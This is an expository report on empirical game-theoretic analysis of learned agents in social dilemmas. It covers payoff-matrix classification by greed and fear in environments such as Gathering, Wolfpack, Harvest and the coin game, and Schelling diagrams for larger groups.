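# Empirical game-theoretic analysis of learned policies in social dilemmas

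## From trained agents to a table of payoffs

Empirical game-theoretic analysis uses simulation to study strategic behaviour in situations with too many moves, too much hidden information or too much chance to write down and solve as a game. The analyst picks a few complete ways of playing, runs them against each other many times and enters the average payoffs in a table. The table defines a much smaller game, which the analyst can study with ordinary game theory. Machine learning researchers use the method on agents that learned their behaviour by trial and error, including agents in social dilemmas, where the individual's interests conflict with the group's.

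A trained agent of this kind is usually a neural network, and its parameters do not show whether its owner would do better with a different one. A payoff table can show, for the agents it includes, who would gain by switching and to which agent, given what everyone else is running.

### Social dilemmas in four numbers

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners in separate cells each decide whether to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners.

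Without the story, four payoffs remain. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a two-player game with these payoffs as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

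- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both, so there is some reason to defect.

The condition 2R > T + S ensures that two players earn more by steadily cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other, which gives each an average of (T + S)/2. If T were 7, R were 3 and S were 0, alternating would give each player an average of 3.5, so steady cooperation would no longer be the best they could do together.

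Greed is the payoff difference T − R, and fear is the payoff difference P − S. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, explicitly excludes any thoughts or feelings that the everyday words might suggest, and the same restriction is sensible for neural networks. The three classic games differ in whether they contain greed, fear or both. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

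| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Stag hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, since a player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator and 1 by defecting on a defector. Chicken has only greed, because a player facing a defector gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. In the stag hunt, nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will. The payoffs can change considerably without changing the type of game. Leibo and colleagues set T at 4 in their prisoner's dilemma, which halves the greed. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026), a paper on steering learning agents towards efficient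 outcomes, still uses all three games as test cases, and its stag hunt pays 3 for mutual defection, which triples the fear.

### Policies as moves

Cooperating is a single move in a matrix game, but almost never in the environments where researchers train agents. Leibo and colleagues built a grid game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples for 1,000 steps and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. An agent cooperates by leaving the other alone over the whole episode, rather than by choosing any one of its eight actions, such as stepping forward or turning left.

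The usual formal model of such an environment is a Markov game. It has a set of states, and in each state all players choose actions simultaneously. The state and the joint action determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Players may see only part of the state. In Gathering, for example, each agent sees a window of the grid, mostly ahead of it. A matrix game is the special case with one state and nothing hidden.

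A policy assigns a probability to each action for every observation an agent might make. The players' policies and the episode's starting state determine each player's expected long-run payoff, V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where E is the average over chance, rₜ is the player's reward at step t, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A pair of policies therefore gives each player one expected payoff, however long the episode or intricate the behaviour, so a whole policy can be treated as a single move.

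A meta-game is a game in which a player's only move is to choose a whole policy, learning algorithm or model. *CoopEval* (2026) includes one in which each player chooses a language model to play on its behalf, and *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) constructs one for competing pricing agents.

The vocabulary for analysing a meta-game is that of game theory in general, and Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, give the standard definitions. A profile is one choice of policy for every player. A best response is a policy that earns the most against given policies of the others. A player's regret is the most it could gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs:

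regret = (best payoff available against the others' policies) − (payoff from the current policy)

The regret of a profile is the largest regret among its players. A Nash equilibrium is a profile with zero regret. Players may also choose at random among policies, in which case the payoffs are averages over the random choices. An equilibrium without randomness is called pure.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual cooperation has a regret of 2, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Mutual defection has a regret of zero and is the only equilibrium. Chicken has two pure equilibria, each with one cooperator and one defector. Switching would lower the defector's payoff from 4 to 3 and the cooperator's from 1 to 0. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, although each player gets 4 from the first and only 1 from the second.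 Regret measures only what a player could gain by switching alone, so mutual defection in the stag hunt has zero regret even though both players would gain by switching together.

### Filling in the table

The underlying game is the full environment with every policy that could be played in it. It is far too large to tabulate, so the analyst begins with a list of policies, which may be handwritten rules or the products of training runs. A training run is one complete training of agents from one random seed. The restricted game is the game in which players may choose only from this list. The analyst simulates each of its profiles, many times if chance plays a part, and enters the average payoff in the corresponding cell of the table. A meta-game whose payoffs come from simulated play is an empirical game. The analyst solves it, looks for policies outside the list that would do well against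 the solution, adds them, simulates the new match-ups and solves again.

Wellman and colleagues apply these steps to an auction. Three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another, and each bidder offers a fixed fraction of the value the next good would add to its holdings: 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. After 10,000 simulations per profile, the table has a single pure equilibrium, in which everyone bids 0.3 and earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who alone switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9. They then test a new fraction, 0.4. A lone bidder who uses it earns about 50.5, less than 51.5, so the equilibrium still holds with 0.4 added. They do not test other fractions or more sophisticated ways of bidding.

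The table grows quickly, since n players and k policies give kⁿ profiles, or 27 in the auction. When the players are interchangeable, only the number using each policy matters, so the auction needs ten profiles and a five-player version needs 21. Checking a proposed equilibrium requires far fewer profiles than filling the table: only the proposed profile and those reached when one player switches policy, which in the auction is three of the ten.

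The approach came out of research on automated trading. Wellman and colleagues trace the first explicit game model of this kind to William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, which estimated payoffs for bidding strategies in a supply-chain auction. Walsh then joined an IBM group studying pricing and bidding among software agents, with up to twenty agents and three strategies. The group's 2002 paper was the first to argue openly for equilibrium analysis of games derived from simulation. *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, 2006) gave the method its name. The word "empirical" distinguished it from the game theory of the time, which mostly deduced results from a game already specified.

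An empirical game can differ from the underlying game in three ways, and most of the method's technical literature deals with one of them. First, the simulator is a model. This hardly matters for a grid world that exists only as software, but it matters a great deal when someone uses the grid world to represent a fishery or a market. Second, the table leaves out most policies, so an equilibrium of the table is an equilibrium only against the alternatives included. Third, the payoffs are averages of noisy samples, so a small difference between two cells may be due to chance.

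### The three-policy table

A small example, simple enough to work out by hand, shows how much depends on the list. Two players meet in a prisoner's dilemma and play it for ten rounds, with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 5. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, call these the conventional values; the political scientist Robert Axelrod used them in the computer tournaments that made the repeated game famous. Each player chooses one of three policies before the first round:

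- The unconditional cooperator cooperates in every round.
- The unconditional defector defects in every round.
- The reciprocator cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the other player did in the round before. This is the rule known as tit-for-tat.

Most cells need no calculation. Neither cooperators nor reciprocators defect first, so each player in any pairing of them gets 3 per round. A defector gets 5 per round against a cooperator, who gets 0, and two defectors get 1 each.

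The pairing of defector and reciprocator takes a little more work. In the first round the reciprocator cooperates and gets 0, while the defector gets 5. From the second round on, the reciprocator copies the defection, and both get 1 in each of the nine rounds left. The defector's total is 5 + 9 = 14, or 1.4 per round. The reciprocator's is 0 + 9 = 9, or 0.9 per round. The table gives the row player's payoff per round:

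| | Cooperator | Defector | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Reciprocator | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

The best response to a policy is the row with the highest payoff in that policy's column. Against a defector, defecting earns 1, reciprocating 0.9 and cooperating 0. Mutual defection is therefore a strict equilibrium, since either player would lose by switching alone. Against a reciprocator, reciprocating and cooperating both earn 3, while defecting earns 1.4. Mutual reciprocation is therefore also an equilibrium, but not a strict one, because a player could switch to unconditional cooperation without losing anything. No other pure profile is an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation, for instance, has a regret of 2, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

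Adding one policy changes the kind of game, even though the rules of the ten-round game stay the same. With only the cooperator and the defector, the table is the prisoner's dilemma again, and defection is the only equilibrium. With only the reciprocator and the defector, and reciprocation counted as cooperation, the payoffs are R = 3, P = 1, S = 0.9 and T = 1.4. This is a stag hunt, because T is below R, so there is no greed, but P is still above S, so there is a fear of 0.1.

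Axelrod's first tournament produced a bigger table of the same kind, with each of fifteen programs playing 200 rounds against every program, including itself. Tit-for-tat won on average points, but Rapoport and colleagues show how much that victory depended on the format and the scoring. Under a two-stage format, it would have won only 11% of the time. The same scores also show that two players using tit-for-tat would have no regret, since neither could gain by switching to another entry. No program scored more than 600 against tit-for-tat, and tit-for-tat scored exactly 600 against itself. Removing any other program from the tournament would not change this equilibrium, because it depends only on how each entry scores against tit-for-tat, while average points depend on the whole field of opponents.

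Adding another policy to the table could still change this result. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, study the same three policies in a game where another round follows with a fixed probability, and they find the same two pure equilibria when that probability is high enough. They also call the set biased, because it omits other policies that likewise need at most the other player's last move, such as cooperating once and then always defecting. In their evolutionary simulations, the three-policy set modestly but noticeably overstates how much cooperation emerges.

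The omission is more serious in the ten-round game, because the players know which round is the last. The rules are fully specified and no policy uses chance, so one match per pairing gives exact payoffs. But the table leaves out a policy that reciprocates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. Against a reciprocator, this policy scores nine 3s and a 5, for a total of 32 points or 3.2 per round, and the reciprocator has no round left in which to retaliate. Mutual reciprocation therefore has zero regret in the table but a regret of 0.2 in the underlying game. Mutual defection has zero regret in both, since no policy can earn more than 1 per round against an unconditional defector.

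## Classifying two-player environments by their payoff matrix

The cooperator in the three-policy table was easy to identify because each policy followed a hand-written rule. Trained agents aren't labeled, so an analyst who wants one row for cooperation and one for defection must first decide which policies belong in each. Leibo and colleagues developed a procedure for this in 2017, and researchers still use versions of it to check whether a new environment contains a social dilemma.

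A sequential social dilemma, as they define it, has three parts: a Markov game, a set of policies that count as cooperative and a set that count as defecting. No policy may belong to both sets. Take a cooperative policy C and a defecting policy D, fix the starting state, and write V(X, Y) for the long-run payoff of a player who uses X against Y. Four payoffs follow:

R = V(C, C), S = V(C, D), T = V(D, C), P = V(D, D)

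The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, these payoffs meet the same four conditions as in a matrix game.

Policies in such games can be more or less cooperative, so the definition sorts them by a numerical measure, such as aggressiveness, with two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold are cooperative, those above the upper threshold are defecting, and those in between belong to neither set. A dilemma is defined partly by these sets, so choosing different sets for the same environment may produce a different type of dilemma, or none.

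### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, an apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a fixed number of steps. An agent hit twice by its rival's beam is removed from play for a fixed number of steps. A hit itself earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness by how often an agent fired while both agents were in play.

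They varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent was removed from the game, and trained agents for 40 million steps. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and treated the other agent as part of the environment. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or removals longer.

Policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals formed the set of cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals formed the set of defectors. Leibo and colleagues then drew one cooperator and one defector for each player, played these policies against each other for an episode, and entered the rewards in the matching cells. They repeated this until the cell averages settled, and did the same for every combination of apple growth and removal time. A matrix can therefore describe policies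 playing in a setting where neither trained.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and when either touches it, every wolf within a certain radius is rewarded. Each wolf gets more if both are inside the radius, on the reasoning that two wolves can better defend a carcass from scavengers. Leibo and colleagues varied the radius and the size of the group bonus, and measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture. Some wolves learned to cooperate by finding each other first and hunting together, others by finding the prey and waiting beside it for their partner. The set of cooperative policies came from settings with a large radius and bonus, and the set of defecting policies from settings where both were small.

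### Fear against greed

Leibo and colleagues compared the matrices by plotting fear, P − S, on the horizontal axis and greed, T − R, on the vertical axis. Prisoner's dilemmas fall in the upper right, chicken games in the upper left and stag hunts in the lower right. The three example games at the start of this report are at (1, 2), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), respectively. A matrix in the lower left gives players neither motive to defect, so it is not a dilemma.

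Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take every apple. The fear arises because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, chicken games and stag hunts, depending on the radius and the bonus. The paper's introduction describes both games as prisoner's dilemmas, but only some Wolfpack settings fit that description.

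Fear and greed together settle which pure profiles are equilibria, since a player who considers switching only ever compares T with R or P with S. The plot leaves out R − P, the amount each player loses when both defect instead of cooperating. Two environments can share a point on the plot although mutual defection is a disaster in one and a trifle in the other. The third condition for a dilemma, 2R > T + S, also depends on this missing quantity, because it can be rewritten as

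R − P > greed − fear

A matrix in the upper right corner can fail to meet the definition if greed is large and mutual cooperation is only slightly better than mutual defection.

In an ordinary matrix game, the researcher can choose the coordinates. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so for learning agents on a lattice, setting greed and fear each between 0 and 1. In Gathering and Wolfpack, the researcher has to measure the coordinates, which depend on the policies as well as the rules.

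### Same matrix type, opposite effects of network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents while keeping the environments fixed. In both games, agents defected more when they gave more weight to later rewards and less when they learned from a larger store of past experience. Larger neural networks made agents more likely to defect in Gathering but less likely to in Wolfpack.

Their explanation is that defection is harder to learn than cooperation in Gathering, while the reverse is true in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but to hit the rival it must track and aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, a wolf can ignore its partner when it hunts alone but must adjust to the partner's position when they hunt together. A larger network makes the harder behaviour in each game easier to learn.

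The payoff matrix does not show this difference, because it records only what policies earn after training, not how hard they were to find. If a Gathering setting and a Wolfpack setting had identical values of R, P, S and T, an analyst with only the two matrices would have to make the same prediction for both, and for larger networks that prediction would be wrong in one of them.

### A stag hunt on a grid

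Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, found a similar gap between payoffs and learning in a much simpler environment. Two agents, a stag and two plants share a five-by-five grid, and both agents can see all of it. If the agents reach the stag together, each gets 25. An agent that reaches it alone is mauled and gets −1, and a plant is worth 2. The episode ends once both agents have received a reward, which keeps the game close to a single choice between hunting and foraging.

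Yasir and colleagues made eight variants, which differ in whether the agents start in fixed or random positions, whether the stag does, and whether the stag moves towards the nearest agent or at random. They trained pairs of independent learners five times in each variant. In five variants the agents came to hunt much of the time. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they almost always foraged. Longer training and a search over learning settings did not change this.

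The agents could learn to hunt in those three variants if they started differently. Yasir and colleagues first trained them with foraging worth nothing and a small penalty for every step, and then restored the original rewards. The agents went on earning far more than foraging could pay. This gave the analysts a set of hunters to label as cooperators and a set of foragers to label as defectors. They played them against each other and averaged the rewards over 5,000 episodes. The row player's payoffs in the three variants were:

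| Starting positions | R | P | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed | 15.29 | 1.98 | 0.49 | 2.02 |
| Agents random, stag fixed | 10.76 | 1.93 | 0.45 | 1.95 |
| All random | 8.38 | 1.95 | 0.42 | 1.96 |

All three variants are stag hunts, with fear of about 1.5 and no greed. Yasir and colleagues conclude that the foraging agents had settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning the one that limits the damage from an uncooperative partner. Game theorists usually apply a stricter test, under which a move is risk-dominant if it does better against a partner who is equally likely to make either move. By that test, hunting is risk-dominant in all three variants. With fixed starting positions, hunting averages a payoff of 7.9 against such a partner, while foraging averages 2.0. Hunting has the higher expected payoff once the chance of meeting a hunter exceeds 10% in the first variant, 14%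 in the second and 19% in the third.

The measured payoffs therefore do not explain why the agents foraged. A likelier reason is that agents have not yet learned to hunt when training starts. Two beginners seldom reach a randomly moving stag together, so early attempts to hunt mostly end in a mauling. Yasir and colleagues attribute the result to the environment's complexity. That fits the three variants, but a fourth variant with a randomly moving stag did not end in pure foraging, even though it has more randomness than the first variant in the table.

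The table also shows how much measured payoffs can differ from those implied by the game's rules. Two perfect hunters would get 25 each. The trained "hunters", meaning agents that hunt more than the others do, got 8.38 in the hardest variant, which means they caught the stag together in only about a third of episodes. Against a forager, a perfect hunter would get −1, but the trained hunters averaged nearly 0.5 because they ate a plant about half the time.

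### Harvest and the coin game

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) measured a payoff matrix for a two-agent version of Harvest. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and they never grow back once all of them have been picked. Agents can stun each other, and each agent loses 0.01 per step. Cooperators never stun and sometimes wait for apples to grow back. Defectors stun the other agent and pick everything. The average payoffs per step were about R = 0.3, P = 0.06, S = −0.01 and T = 0.9.

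Altmann and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, since T > R > P > S. But their table is not a social dilemma under the stricter 2017 definition, because it fails the third condition, 2R > T + S. Here 2R is 0.6 and T + S is 0.89, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would average about 0.45 per step, compared with 0.3 for two who always cooperated. Altmann and colleagues mention the third condition, but only for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

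The failure may come from how the cooperators play rather than from Harvest itself. One agent left almost alone in the orchard collected more than two cooperators combined, although two agents could in principle share the work and do at least as well. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, found the same in a related harvesting environment, where trained agents did best with only one agent present. They attribute this to the difficulty of coordination as well as the conflict of interests. Better-coordinated cooperators would raise R, and if R reached about 0.45, the two-agent table would meet the missing condition.

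Altmann and colleagues calculated the matrix for another environment, a coin game, from its rules. Coins of two colours appear one at a time, and each agent owns a colour. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but the coin's owner loses 2 if the other agent takes it. If one of the agents collects a coin at every step and both are equally likely to get a coin they both want, two cooperators each average R = 0.5 per coin and two defectors each average P = 0. Altmann and colleagues give T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, which would put the game on the border of the third condition, with 2R equal to T + S.

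Those two figures, however, are totals for two coins, one of each colour, while R and P are averages for a single coin. Per coin, a lone defector gets 0.5 from coins of its own colour and 0.25 from coins of the other colour, so T is 0.75. The other player gains 0.25 from the coins it reaches first and loses 0.5 when the defector reaches them first, so S is −0.25. With all four payoffs measured per coin, 2R is 1 and T + S is only 0.5, so the game is comfortably within the definition of a prisoner's dilemma.

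Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, found the coin game inadequate for analysing interactions that extend over many steps, a limitation that remains even if its classification by payoff matrix is secure.

So far both players have faced the same payoffs, but *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives each player its own R, P, S and T. Every condition must then hold for both players. Greed counts only if both players have it, and the same is true of fear. In one of the paper's coin games, a coin is worth 1.5 to one agent and 0.5 to the other. The first agent loses 3 when a coin goes to its rival, and the second loses 1. Defection still gave both agents a higher payoff than cooperation. On a plot of fear against greed, such an environment needs two points, one for each player.

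### How the sorting of policies shapes the result

Although the 2017 definition classifies policies by measured behaviour, the experiments classified them by where they had trained. Training conditions can affect more than a policy's aggressiveness. An agent trained where apples were plentiful may never have learned to collect them quickly. Where apples are scarce, it will earn little, partly because it is peaceful and partly because it is slow, but in the matrix the whole loss is counted as an effect of cooperation.

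Demir and colleagues avoid this by imposing cooperation through the rules. Their cooperators in the coin game cannot pick up the other agent's coins. The label then has an exact meaning, although it covers only the kind of cooperation the researcher thought to impose. When the players are language models, researchers can instead instruct them to cooperate or defect. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which studies groups of five, creates its cooperators and defectors by giving the same model different roles in its prompt.

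Sorting by behaviour has a problem of its own, which the three-policy table makes easy to see. Suppose an analyst watches policies play against others of their kind and counts how often they cooperate. Unconditional cooperators and reciprocators both score 100%, so both go into the cooperative set. Let q be the share of unconditional cooperators in that set. The average payoffs per round are then R = 3, P = 1, and

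T = 5q + 1.4(1 − q) = 1.4 + 3.6q

S = 0 × q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.9q

Fear is positive for every q, the share of cooperative policies that are unconditional. Greed is positive only when 1.4 + 3.6q exceeds 3, or when q is above about 0.44. The matrix is therefore a stag hunt below that threshold and a prisoner's dilemma above it, even though the rules, the thresholds and the measured behaviour are the same in both cases.

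A matrix with more than two rows keeps more detail. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) plays policies with several degrees of cooperation against each other, in a version of Gathering and a game about sharing fruit, and reports the rewards for every pair. The extra rows show whether payoffs change gradually or jump at some level of aggression. Reciprocators and unconditional cooperators would still share a row if the measure does not distinguish them.

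The learning algorithm also matters, because it determines which policies there are to classify. Every agent in Gathering and Wolfpack was a deep Q-network, and Leibo and colleagues found that the network's settings change how much agents defect. A different algorithm might produce defectors with better aim, which would raise T, or cooperators that dodge the beam, which would raise S. If S rose above P, fear would no longer be a reason to defect, and a prisoner's dilemma would become a game of chicken.

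These small shifts matter most near the axes of the plot. In two-agent Harvest, greed is 0.6 but fear is only 0.07, based on payoffs that Altmann and colleagues report as approximate. If stunned cooperators earned 0.08 more per step, the game would be chicken. Averaging over more episodes gives a more precise payoff for the policies in the sets, but it does not show how much that payoff would differ with another training run.

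Willis and colleagues, who include Leibo, define the dilemma without a matrix of types. They still speak of cooperative and defecting policies but require that cooperation always raise the group's total reward. Two-agent Harvest fails this test too, since the total rises from 0.6 to 0.89 when one of two cooperators defects. To avoid judging each policy by its behaviour, Willis and colleagues treat agents as fully cooperative when their total reward matches that of agents trained to maximise the total. They then find the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains worthwhile, with the rest going to the others. For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is 60%. Against a cooperator, a player who keeps a share s gets 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so defecting is better once s exceeds 60%. The limit against a defector is higher,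 at 80%.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the price of anarchy instead of policy labels. This is the ratio of the total payoff under coordinated play to the total under individually rational play, and any value above 1 indicates a dilemma. For the same prisoner's dilemma, it is 6/2 = 3. For the example stag hunt, it is either 4 or 1, depending on which equilibrium counts as individually rational. In a large environment, the analyst may not know the equilibria.

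### What follows from a label

If the average payoffs are accurate, evidence of greed or fear in the matrix also applies to the underlying game. When T exceeds R, a player paired with one of the cooperators gains on average by switching from its cooperative policy to a defecting one, and it can make the same switch in the underlying game, whatever other policies exist there. Mutual cooperation between these policies in two-agent Harvest therefore has a regret of at least 0.6 per step.

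A motive that is absent from the payoff matrix may still be present in the environment. The matrix for reciprocators and unconditional defectors contains no greed only because it omits the policy that defects only in the tenth round. Similarly, a "stag hunt" label for trained agents means only that the defectors in the matrix fail to exploit the cooperators in it.

For the same reason, a "prisoner's dilemma" label establishes only that a defector would lose by switching to one of the listed cooperators, not that mutual defection is an equilibrium of the environment. An aggressive agent in Gathering might gain by switching to a policy in neither set, such as one that dodges the beam and keeps picking apples.

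The label also treats cooperation as a choice that each player makes once, before the episode begins. Agents in Gathering can see each other when they are close enough, so over 1,000 steps a policy could stay peaceful until the rival fires and then fire back. A two-row matrix can't show whether such a policy would make peace worthwhile. To find out, the analyst has to write or train the policy and add it as a third row.

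## Schelling diagrams for larger groups

A two-player payoff matrix has four cells. When N players each choose between cooperation and defection, the matrix has 2ᴺ cells with N payoffs in each, or 160 payoffs for five players and 896 for seven. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced the matrix with a Schelling diagram when they extended the definition of a sequential social dilemma to larger groups in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. The diagram needs only ten payoffs for five players and fourteen for seven.

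The economist Thomas Schelling drew such diagrams for either-or choices in which each person's payoff depends on what the others choose. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with ice hockey players who went without helmets because everyone else did, although one said that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Schelling assumes that the players are interchangeable, as in the auction example, so only the number of cooperators matters and the diagram needs few payoffs.

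Schelling also gives a case in which the outcome depends on how people are arranged as well as on how many make each choice. Everyone needs 100 watts to read by and owns a 60-watt lamp, and a neighbour's lamp counts for half. A person whose own lamp and both neighbours' lamps are on has 120 watts. In a circle, everyone can therefore read as long as all the lamps are on. In a row, the people at the ends have one neighbour and only 90 watts, so they switch off, then the people next to them do, and so on until every lamp is off.

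A Schelling diagram plots a player's payoff against x, the number of other players who cooperate. The curve C(x) gives the payoff for cooperating and D(x) gives the payoff for defecting, so the gap between them at any x is what a player gains or loses by switching. To estimate the curves for trained agents, an analyst plays groups with every number of cooperators from 0 to N and averages the rewards of cooperators and defectors separately in each group.

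### A cleaning game for five players

Suppose five players share a polluted river, and each decides whether to help clean it. With 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 cleaners, every player receives a benefit of 0, 1, 5, 6, 7 or 8, respectively. Cleaning costs the cleaner 2. A player who cleans alongside one other player is one of two cleaners, so it gets 5 − 2 = 3. The full diagram, written as a table, is:

| Other players who clean (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
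|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cleaning, C(x) | −1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Payoff from not cleaning, D(x) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Greed is the gain from defecting when everyone else cooperates, D(4) − C(4) = 1. Fear is the gain from defecting when nobody else cooperates, D(0) − C(0) = 1. If both are positive in a two-player game, defection is the better choice whatever the other player does. Defection is not always better in this game, because when exactly one other player cleans, a player gets 3 by cleaning and 1 by not cleaning.

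A group is in equilibrium if no member gains by switching between cooperation and defection. In a group with m cooperators, each cooperator has m − 1 cooperating partners and each defector has m, so equilibrium requires that C(m − 1) is at least D(m − 1) and that D(m) is at least C(m). A group with no cleaners is in equilibrium because a lone cleaner would get −1 instead of 0. A group with two cleaners is also in equilibrium because either cleaner would drop from 3 to 1 by stopping, and a third cleaner would get 4 instead of 5. No other number of cleaners is an equilibrium. If all five cleaned, each would get 6, more than anyone gets in either equilibrium, but any one of them could get 7 by stopping.

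Schelling also asks how many players must cooperate for the cooperators to do better than they would under universal defection. Here each player gets 0 under universal defection, a lone cleaner gets −1 and two cleaners get 3 each, so the answer is two. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) call this number the minimum viable coalition size in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, and note that a dilemma with a larger one generally takes more coordination to resolve.

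A viable coalition need not be stable. Suppose instead that cleaning lowered a player's own payoff by 4 and each cleaner raised every player's payoff by 2. The minimum viable coalition would be three cleaners, who would get 2 each, but any one of them could get 4 by stopping. In the only equilibrium, nobody would clean the river.

### The definition for N players

Hughes and colleagues write R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors in a group with ℓ cooperators in total. One of their conditions for a social dilemma is R_c(N) > R_c(0), meaning that a cooperator gets a higher payoff when everyone cooperates than when exploited by defectors. But R_c(0) is undefined, because a group with no cooperators has no cooperator payoffs to average.

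Their conditions for fear and greed have a related problem. Both compare R_d(i) with R_c(i), which in this notation are the payoffs of a defector and a cooperator in the same group, not what a player would gain by switching. In the cleaning game, defectors get 2 more than cooperators in every mixed group, even the group with two cleaners, where a cleaner would lose by stopping.

The two-player examples in the supplement to Hughes and colleagues make sense only if i counts the other players who cooperate. *Predicting human cooperation* (2024) corrects the exploitation condition in this way and writes it as R_c(N − 1) > R_c(0). *OpenSocialJax* repeats the original conditions in its main text, but its appendix uses the curves C(x) and D(x) defined above. With those curves, a game and its two sets of policies form a social dilemma if:

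- C(N − 1) > D(0), so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- C(N − 1) > C(0), so mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone.
- D(x) > C(x) when x is small enough (fear) or when x is large enough (greed), or both.

For two players, C(1), C(0), D(1) and D(0) are R, S, T and P. The N-player conditions match those for a matrix game, except that they have no equivalent of 2R > T + S. The two-agent Harvest matrix that failed that inequality in the previous section is therefore a dilemma under the N-player definition.

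Without that condition, a group's total payoff may be highest when some of its members defect. Schelling deliberately allows for this. In his vaccination example, the best coverage for the whole population is probably below 100%, because the protection against contagion levels off while every vaccination still carries a risk.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) exclude such cases by requiring that cooperation always raise the group's total payoff, as they also do in their 2025 paper. The cleaning game meets this condition, since its total payoff rises from 0 to 3, 21, 24, 27 and 30 as the number of cleaners rises from zero to five. If the fifth cleaner raised everyone's benefit only from 7 to 7.2, the total would fall from 27 to 26. The game would then still be a dilemma under the 2018 definition, but not under the stricter one.

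### Forced cooperation in Harvest and Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues drew diagrams for two five-player environments. In their version of Harvest, a picked apple has a 5% chance of growing back at each step if at least three apples are close by, a 0.5% chance if there is one, and no chance if there are none. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples in a separate field. No apples grow once waste covers 40% of the river, and every episode starts with too much waste for apples to grow.

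To obtain cooperators and defectors, they changed the environments so that some agents had no choice. In Harvest, they prevented the cooperators from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they removed the defectors' ability to clean and gave the cooperators a small reward based on the group's success to encourage them to clean. They then trained the agents and plotted the payoffs. They write that the diagrams "prove" that both environments are social dilemmas.

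Forcing the behaviour does not by itself undermine this claim. An unrestricted agent could also leave sparse apples alone or refuse to clean, so the forced policies and any gain from switching between them also exist in the original games. The group reward helps agents learn to clean, and it does not distort the diagram as long as the plotted payoffs exclude it.

The payoff for mutual defection in Cleanup is less informative. The river is already too dirty for apples to grow, and five agents who cannot clean it will collect none, so D(0) must be zero. Any group that gets apples growing will do better, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection almost by construction.

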